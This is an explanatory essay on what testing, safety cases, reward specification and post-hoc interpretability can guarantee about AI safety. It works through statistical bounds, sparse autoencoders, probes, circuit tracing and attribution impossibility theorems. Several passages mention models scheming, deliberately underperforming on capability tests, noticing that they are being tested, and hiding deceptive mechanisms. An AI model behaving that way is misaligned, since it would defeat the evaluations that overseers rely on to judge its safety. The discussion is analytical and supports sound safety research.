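# What Post-Hoc Interpretability and Reward Specification Can Guarantee About AI Safety, and What Safety by Design Would Require

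## What a safety guarantee is and where it can come from

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Two of its most common methods act on models whose inner workings nobody wrote. *Post-hoc interpretability* explains a model after it has been trained. *Reward specification* determines how a model's behaviour is scored during training, either by a hand-written rule or by one learned from human judgements. A much smaller line of work, *safety by design*, tries to choose the architecture, the training objective or the surrounding system so that a safety property follows from the construction. Whether any of these methods can guarantee safety, rather than just help with it, depends partly on how a model acquires its behaviour.

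### How developers make a model

In conventional software, an engineer writes the instructions and can usually point to the lines that produce a given behaviour. A neural network has no such lines. It is a very large mathematical function made of layers of simple units, and what it computes depends on the strengths of the connections between them, known as weights. Engineers run examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The engineers write this procedure but don't choose the resulting weights themselves. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

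The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers refine in post-training. They may train it further on selected examples, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, the output receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score can come from human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then add filters, tools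 and an interface, and release the system.

Reward specification is part of post-training. Post-hoc interpretability can start once there are trained weights. Safety by design mostly happens before training, while the architecture and objective can still be chosen, though some proposals leave the model unchanged and change the system around it.

### What a guarantee has to state

A safety guarantee is a claim that a stated property holds over a stated range of situations, under stated assumptions, with a stated confidence. "This chatbot is safe" includes none of the four. An example that includes all four is the claim, made with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a thousand of the chatbot's answers to English-language requests will contain working instructions for a poison, provided that next year's requests resemble last month's. This claim may be false, but it can be tested.

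The assumptions are the part that readers most easily skip. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, meaning machines such as cars and robots in which software controls something physical. They separate an abstract guarantee, which holds for a mathematical description of the machine, from an operational guarantee, which holds for the machine on the road. Write *m* for the description, *x* for the data behind it, *w* for the real system and *e* for its environment. Their scheme is then:

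(abstract guarantee holds for *m*, *x*) and (assumptions hold for *w*, *e*, *m*, *x*) ⇒ (operational guarantee holds for *w*, *e*)

A proof establishes only the first bracket. One common assumption, "no distribution shift", is that the inputs the machine receives in operation follow the same statistical pattern as the data in *x*. If that assumption fails, the theorem is still true, but nobody can rely on it for this machine. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees. The papers rarely stated their assumptions about neural components explicitly, which is a concern for systems that consist largely of neural networks.

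Claims that fit the definition vary widely in strength. A proof deduces that the property holds in every situation in the range, so the only remaining doubt is whether its assumptions hold. A probabilistic bound gives a maximum chance of failure. If that maximum is calculated from test data, it can be too low, but the method limits how often this happens. A statistical estimate is a best guess from data and can be too high or too low.

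Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, produced estimates of this last kind. They measured each test query's probability of producing a harmful answer, even when it was too small for ordinary testing to detect, and extrapolated the upper tail to much larger numbers of queries. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their tests on the single most dangerous query, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Developers can use such estimates to decide what to fix before release, but the estimates are not upper bounds on the risk.

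A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal practice to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The evidence may include proofs, bounds and estimates, but getting from the evidence to the conclusion requires judgement. Google DeepMind, for instance, wrote a safety case arguing that a model lacked the abilities it would need for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers would reject. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that 9 of the 11 tests of situational awareness depended on the same ability, noticing that a task is impossible without changing a configuration file. The outside reviewers also found the argument circular, because a model with even modest strategic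 awareness would have a reason to do badly on tests for that awareness. A low score therefore counts as evidence only if the ability is already absent.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

A single dangerous answer shows that a model can produce one, but showing that it cannot requires covering every situation the guarantee covers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats this as a basic difference between safety research and the rest of the field, which usually aims only to demonstrate what a system can do. Before language models existed, Bertolino and Strigini noted in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that no testing short of exhaustive testing can prove a program free of faults. Exhaustive testing is impossible for a language model because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts just ten fragments long,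 and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of researchers, accepts the consequence that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

This asymmetry applies much less to claims that a model rarely causes harm than to claims that it never does. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a test run with no harmful answers to a run with one, as evidence on whether a model's harm rate is at some feared level or half that level. With 520 prompts and a feared level of 1%, the clean run carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as the run with one harmful answer. Even the single harmful answer favours the lower rate here, since the feared level would produce about five. Below a feared level of roughly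 0.13%, the single harmful answer is the stronger evidence, and at one in 100,000 it carries about 266 times as much as the clean run. Tests of ordinary size therefore provide much evidence about common failures and very little about rare ones.

### What ten thousand clean tests establish

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, and a tester runs *N* independent tests. The chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The tester looks for the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

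(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. A tester who has seen no failures can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/*N*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for reading reports of operations without complications, and gave it for *N* above 30.

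Ten thousand tests without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.03%. The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses, a conversion that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to deployed models. At 0.03%, a billion uses would give 300,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the tests do not rule out 300,000. A billion uses is realistic, since Jones and colleagues note that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while typical evaluations use hundreds to thousands.

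Kaur's calculations show how easily an unsafe model can pass. The table lists Kaur's probabilities and how many failures each rate would produce in a billion uses.

| True failure rate | Expected failures in a billion uses | Chance of a clean run, 520 tests | Chance of a clean run, 10,000 tests | Chance of a clean run, 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
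| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 59.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A tester would need about three billion tests without a failure to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a billion uses. Assurance for systems that can cause severe harm typically requires a failure rate about that low. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case point out that no known method can demonstrate such a rate by black-box testing alone, that is, by only feeding in inputs and checking outputs.

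The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent and that deployment resembles them. Test writers often produce families of prompts from a shared template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family tends to handle the others. If each family has 25 prompts and their results have a modest correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction cuts the effective number of tests to about 29% of the actual number. By this rough estimate, 10,000 prompts provide as much evidence as about 2,900 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 300,000 failures in a billion to about a million.

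The problem is worse if deployment does not resemble the tests. If all of a model's failures lie among inputs that the tests almost never cover but users constantly send, the model could pass any number of tests and still fail on nearly every real use. Without some assumption linking the tests to deployment, passing them puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary traffic, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show how well the test prompts match those. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that models can now often detect that they are in a test. This weakens the link between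 tests and deployment in a way that adding more prompts of the same kind cannot fix.

Published results do not always include the numbers needed for the calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results in developers' reports. One OpenAI figure is a count of repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic figure is a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither count can be used directly as *N*. A 0% reported without a denominator may have been rounded, so the assumption of zero failures may be false.

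### Evidence beyond testing, and safety by design

Better tests can provide some of the missing evidence. Kaur considers an expert attack campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts when the feared harm rate is one in a thousand. But both percentages are hard to determine. Measuring the 90% requires a reference model that already has the dangerous ability, and the 10% is even harder to establish.

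Inspecting a model provides a different kind of evidence from testing it. Two models can give the same answers even though one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input. Barez and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons to study a model's internals. If inspectors knew how a model produces its refusals, they might be able to argue from that mechanism and rely less on the assumption that deployment resembles the tests. Reward specification does not provide such an argument by itself. It often improves behaviour, but developers usually find out how well it worked by testing.

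Engineers in older fields rely heavily on how a system is built to make it safe. On a train with automatic air brakes, pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, and a break in the pipe applies them. The carriages will therefore brake if the train comes apart, provided that each carriage's reservoir holds air and the parts are sound. Engineers can conclude this from how the brake works, without relying on a long run of uneventful journeys. In ordinary engineering, safety by design means choosing the construction so that a hazard cannot arise, or so that a failure leaves the system in a safe state. Feakins and colleagues make the same point about aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because test planes did not crash. Manufacturers still test, for example against bird strikes, but the test is one step in a longer argument.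 Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly rest on a developer having looked for problems in a finished model and found none.

In AI, the phrase covers several proposals. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses it for attempts to build intrinsically safe systems, for instance with formal proofs about behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists translating what a network has learned into ordinary code, assembling systems from small verified components, and building verifiable models of how an AI system affects its surroundings. One framework combines such a world model with a specification and a verifier. Other researchers restrict training so that a network's internals are readable, try to train predictors that have no goals, or give agents limited or uncertain objectives. These proposals do not all aim at the same property,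 so a readable network may still do harm, and a predictor without goals may be as opaque as any other network.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current methods for putting quantitative bounds on behaviour are neither common nor practical for the most advanced systems. The companies that build those systems had published little on the subject, at least until 2024. Delaney and colleagues classified 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned 31 to improving human feedback, 19 to the study of model internals and 2 to safety by design.

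## How a trained model is explained after the fact

Post-hoc interpretability starts from a trained network and the numbers it computes. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to the numbers in that list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The numbers a network computes internally while processing an input are called *activations*, and they include the residual stream's values at each layer and token. Anyone who has the model's weights can read these numbers exactly, or change them partway through a computation and see how the output changes. It is much harder to establish what the numbers mean. Some methods show only that the activations contain a piece of information, while others test whether the model's output depends on it.

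### Input attribution and linear probes

Input attribution takes one input and one output of the model and scores each word or pixel of the input. The simplest version, a saliency map, uses the gradient to measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. If an image classifier answers "wolf" and the highest scores fall on the snow in the background, a developer has good reason to check the training photographs. The scores are evidence that the answer is sensitive to the snow, but they do not show how the network got from the snow to the answer.

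Even the claim about sensitivity needs care. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, and an attribution map that stays the same when the parameters change cannot describe what they do.

A linear probe works on activations. A researcher collects prompts with known labels, for instance harmful and harmless requests, runs the model on them and stores the activation *h* from one layer. The probe is a simple classifier fitted to these examples:

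ŷ = g(*Wh* + *b*)

The probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and a function *g* turns the sum into a prediction. If the probe predicts the label well on new examples, a simple formula can recover it from the activations.

A probe that accurately predicts a label from a model's activations does not show that the model uses that information. Later layers may not use it, or the probe may have found something that only correlates with the label, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A very flexible probe can also succeed by fitting noise. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. To find out whether the model relies on the information, they have to change the activation along the direction the probe found and see whether the output changes accordingly.

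### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only concepts that researchers have already named and labelled, while a sparse autoencoder is meant to find concepts without labels. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so it is hard to identify concepts by examining neurons one at a time. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept.

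The autoencoder rewrites an activation *h* as a sum of a few such directions:

*z* = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*h* = *W*_dec *z* + *b* + ε

The first line is the encoder, which produces the sparse code *z*, a list usually several times longer than *h* in which nearly all entries are zero. The function σ sets negative values to zero. In the second line, each column of the decoder matrix *W*_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of *z* is how strongly that feature is active. The bias *b* is a constant offset, and the residual ε is whatever the sum does not capture.

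Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise the average over many activations of

‖*h* − (*W*_dec *z* + *b*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared size of the residual. The second adds up the entries of the code, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Counting the non-zero entries would penalize non-sparse codes more directly, but the count does not change when an entry shrinks slightly, so gradient-based training would get no signal from it. Designers usually fix the length of each decoder column at one. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the code and lengthen the columns to compensate, which lowers the penalty without making the code sparser.

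*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses dictionaries of this kind with 16,000 to a million features. In one with about 131,000 features, an average of 114 were active at a time.

A feature is still only a column of numbers, so researchers have to label it. They gather the texts on which it is most active and ask a person, or more often another language model, what the texts have in common. They then test how well the label predicts the feature's activity on further text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says the process becomes less reliable at this stage, since a label that passes the test may fail on different data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly, although its automatic label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

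The residual ε has several sources. Some features are missing from the dictionary, perhaps because they were too rare in the training text. The penalty also shrinks active entries below their proper size, which adds to ε. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping only the *k* largest entries and dropping the size penalty. Finally, some of what the network represents may not be a sum of a few fixed directions, and no dictionary of this form would capture it.

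The features are less stable than their labels make them appear. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features reappear when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. A general feature can also fail to activate on some cases it should cover. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of the general feature's direction. If two dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well with different features, a good reconstruction cannot show that either one contains the model's own concepts.

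### Tracing a circuit

Circuit discovery tests what causes an output by intervening. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and let *M* measure how strongly it prefers "Paris" to "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on the same sentence about the Colosseum and stores the activations. The model then processes the Eiffel Tower sentence again, but this time the researcher overwrites the activations of one component, *S*, with the stored ones. This is activation patching, and the effect of the component is

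*s*(*S*, *x*) = *M*(normal run on *x*) − *M*(run on *x* with *S* replaced)

If the preference for "Paris" collapses, *S* carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. In ablation, the replacement is zero or an average value.

A circuit is a part of the network, or a graph of features, said to carry out one behaviour. A program can find one automatically by working backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and deleting those whose effect falls below a threshold. This takes a separate run for every connection. A faster method estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, but it can miss interactions between components.

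The best-known circuit continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C. Researchers traced how this happens in a two-layer model that consists only of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. When the model reaches the second B, a head in the second layer uses that information to attend to C and raises its probability. Removing these heads damages the behaviour, as the explanation predicts. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

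A proposed circuit is necessary if the behaviour suffers when researchers disable it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they replace everything else in the model. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely necessary, sufficient and small at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Passing such a test supports a causal claim, which a probe alone cannot do, but only for the inputs the researchers tried and the replacement values they chose.

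The components in such a circuit are often as hard to interpret as the network itself. A newer approach therefore approximates some of the model's blocks with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder uses a small number of active features to predict a block's output. Researchers can then draw a graph of which features influenced which others on a given prompt.

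### Putting activations into words

An expert still has to interpret all of these outputs. Since about 2020 researchers have also tried to translate activations directly into language. The earliest tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an activation from a middle layer, which gives the word the model would predict if it stopped there. Later tools use a second language model, called an activation verbaliser, that is trained to answer questions about an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version called Activation Oracles, which accept any question in ordinary language. To train a verbaliser this way, researchers need examples for which they already know what the activation contains.

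*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses English text in place of the sparse code. One copy of the target model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and reconstructs the activation from it. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. Training from unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written of the text leading up to each activation. After this initial training, the system explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%.

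The same paper includes a causal test. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The second line then often ended in "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, but it is still evidence that the description captured something the model was using to plan the rhyme.

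Nothing in the training objective requires the descriptions to be true, however, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that they can contain verifiably false claims about the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) shows that reconstruction can succeed even when the descriptions are untrue. It compares two such systems trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had the usual warm start, and the other started from false summaries written by Claude. The second system ended up explaining 68% of the variance, against 70% for the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the first system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

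These were small systems trained on little data. In the same post's figures for Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular entities and 24% of claims about details. Its reconstruction score was also lower, at 61%. One possible reason for the mismatch is that much of the useful information is in the last part of a description, which quotes the word the model has just read. Claude usually quoted that word correctly even when told to make everything else up.

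Critics also object that a verbaliser might work out what text the model was reading and comment on that text, which would reveal nothing about the model. This is known as text inversion. Barez and colleagues cite findings that it is common, and that a system with no access to the target model's internals can solve standard tests of verbalisers. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that rules out text inversion in one setting. Three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to conceal a different word, received identical text. A verbaliser trained only on the original model gave a different answer for each copy, and these differences can only have come from the activations.

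*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related test in which Qwen3-8B had to infer facts about a text, such as the native language of an English essay's writer. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions can therefore bring out information that the model does not state when asked. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it shares that model's background knowledge, and that current work does not separate what the verbaliser reads in the activations from what it already knew.

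### How the methods fare on useful tasks

A dictionary of features can't be checked against a language model's true concepts, because no one has a list of them. One alternative is to test whether the features help with a task people already care about. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a test, in which they tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of the company's open models.

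The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage here, because a probe that relied on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts and so cope better with new ones.

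An ordinary linear probe detected harmful prompts of unfamiliar kinds better than probes built on autoencoder features. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

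In a second experiment, the researchers trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation, which omits the residual. This lowered AUC by about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on the shifted set, or 0.039 with the autoencoder whose training included chat data. The residual therefore contained information about harmful intent, and a developer who checked the autoencoder only on familiar prompts would have missed its loss.

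Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with 113 classification tasks ranging from grammar to news headlines. They concentrated on conditions in which readable features ought to help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. For the first two, they tried several methods and kept whichever did best on validation data, as a practitioner might. Adding autoencoder probes to the options did not improve the final result on average. For wrong labels and shifted data, they compared the two kinds of probe directly, and the autoencoders again gave no advantage.

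Probes on autoencoder features beat the alternatives on 2.2% of the datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use every token in the prompt and the alternatives could use only the last one, but fell to 8.7% when both could use every token. An earlier study had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder features, and Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because it compared them with weak alternatives.

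They also found that a feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond at all to the French phrase for "living room".

Sparse autoencoders did help both teams find flaws in their data. At Google DeepMind, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such patterns before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws, but could also find them with simpler methods.

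The Google DeepMind team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and deprioritised fundamental research on them. Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, disputed the inference. He argued that even a perfect dictionary of features might not produce probes that generalise better, so the experiment tests a hypothesis about classifiers and is weak evidence about whether autoencoders find the right features. He also does not count a linear probe as interpretability when people use it only to classify. On that view, the probe's success suggests that interpretability in general is needed less often. One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is an important task, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept.

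Marks is right that the result does not settle how good the features are. Both studies also began with a concept that people had already defined and labelled, which is the case where a probe works best. Neither tested whether a method could find a problem that nobody has thought of, which is the main reason to want one that needs no labels. But for a developer who knows what to watch for and has examples, the evidence clearly favours the linear probe.

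Later work has not overturned this. Kantamneni and colleagues had already compared eight autoencoder designs and found no statistically significant improvement in the newer ones. Barez and colleagues conclude from more recent benchmarks that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably make an autoencoder more useful. Research on autoencoders continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

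Results for verbalisers are mixed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the activations of an original model from those of a fine-tuned copy and puts the difference into words. This revealed the hidden word in most of the copies trained to conceal one. On the harder task of detecting a model that fine-tuning had made broadly harmful, the method beat a baseline that used only the model's outputs but did worse than the best existing tools. Barez and colleagues also cite a study in which AI agents had to predict how a model would behave in altered situations. Agents with tools that read activations did no better than agents that had only transcripts.

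### Three gaps between an explanation and the model

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs. Barez and colleagues name three ways an explanation can look successful without being faithful.

First, **an autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations without reconstructing the computation that produced them**. When researchers used cross-layer transcoders to replace all the blocks they were meant to imitate in an 18-layer model, the most likely next word matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the imitation match exactly on a single prompt by fixing the attention patterns and other values from the original run and adding a correction for the error at each layer. These steps guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the readable features account for the model's output.

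The second gap is that **a circuit that suffices may be incomplete**. It may reproduce a behaviour on every test example while other routes through the network handle unusual cases or act as a backup. This matters most when the safety claim is that something is absent. If an analysis covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception, the mechanism may be in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they examined, for instance that they found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. Researchers can support that claim, but it does not show that the model cannot deceive.

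Third, **a plausible feature may not be the one the model uses**. A feature that is active whenever a text mentions lying may have no influence on whether the model lies. A safety team might inspect the thousand features with the most suspicious labels, find that none of them contributes to deception, and miss features with harmless labels that do. To find out whether a feature matters, researchers have to suppress it and activate it on its own, and check whether only the related behaviour changes.

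Careful experiments narrow these gaps but do not necessarily close them, as studies of very simple networks show. The networks had learned a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set into a third. For example, one shuffle of five cards followed by another is equivalent to a single shuffle. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how the networks did this in terms of representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, which are subsets of a group with a regular structure, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to third place. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader one that includes them.

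Barez and colleagues conclude from this that several explanations can fit all the available observations, even after extensive reverse engineering. These networks were unusually easy to study because they were tiny compared with a language model and mathematicians completely understood their task, advantages that researchers who study a chatbot don't have.

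## When an explanation can become a proof

Further experiments may settle which explanation of a small network is best. But some limits on explanation are theorems, so experiments will not remove them. Several concern the scores that input attribution gives to input variables.

### What an attribution score leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the variables' scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on a baseline, which is one or more reference inputs. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one variable each, a variable's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, have both properties.

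People usually consult such attribution scores to learn what would happen if a variable changed a little. Suppose three loan models use only income, and all three give a score of 0.6 both to an applicant who earns 50,000 and to the baseline income of 20,000. Around 50,000, one model's score rises with income, another's falls, and the third's stays flat. Because income is the only variable, completeness fixes its attribution at 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 in all three models, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether earning more would help. If the rising model instead gave the baseline 0.1 but behaved the same around 50,000, the attribution would be 0.5, even though the applicant's score and the effect of earning slightly more would be unchanged. Because of linearity, the same problem arises in models with many variables.

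The theorem turns this into a statement about any rule for reading the scores. A user sees the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, for instance "rising" and "falling". Let *specificity* be the user's chance of correctly accepting the first hypothesis, in the worst case over all models for which it is true, and let *sensitivity* be the same for the second. Then, for any complete and linear method,

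specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the model and tosses a coin also gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The result requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as 20,000 does here. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

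The theorem covers only the worst case, but the failures are common even among very simple curves. One example is the family *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x* at *x* = 1, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline whose values average 0 and squared values average 0.6. The slope at 1 is 2*a* − 1, while the attribution is (*a* − 1) − 0.6*a* = 0.4*a* − 1. For about 30% of these curves, those with *a* between 0.5 and 2.5, the output rises with *x* but the attribution is negative. In experiments on eight standard datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at choosing whether to raise or lower a variable and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler local methods such as the gradient sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

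Anyone who can run the loan model can check more directly by entering the same application with incomes of 48,000, 49,000, 51,000 and 52,000 and comparing the scores. These queries measure the behaviour in question, whereas a complete attribution mixes it with the model's behaviour at a distant baseline. Like any test, they establish only what happens at the incomes tried, unless something limits how sharply the output can vary in between.

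*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different result, that when some variables are correlated, no ranking of variables by importance can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it reflects the model, stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained, and complete if it orders every pair of variables (a different sense of "complete" from the one above). Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information. Training with one random seed produces a model that relies more on income, and another seed produces an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income above the ratio for the first model and below it for the second, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to rank the two variables as tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

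Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but the averaged ranking describes the collection of models, and interchangeable variables tie in it. An inspector who cares only about one finished model doesn't need stable rankings. The theorem matters more to a regulator who treats one model's ranking as a fact about the lender's data or policy, because retraining could reverse that ranking.

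### Many explanations for one small network

Attribution reduces a network to a few scores, so it is not very surprising that different models can have the same scores. Circuit analysis uses far more information, including what happens when researchers change the activations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this information is enough to single out one explanation, using tiny networks trained on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the same answers through different intermediate results, so a network that computes one is not computing the other.

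One XOR network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

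Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that might hold the intermediate results. They tested each candidate group causally by changing an intermediate result in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the neurons, and checking whether the two outputs still agreed. The outputs agreed every time for 159 different placements of the intermediate results, including placements for both algorithms. They describe most of the explanations from the two searches as incompatible with one another.

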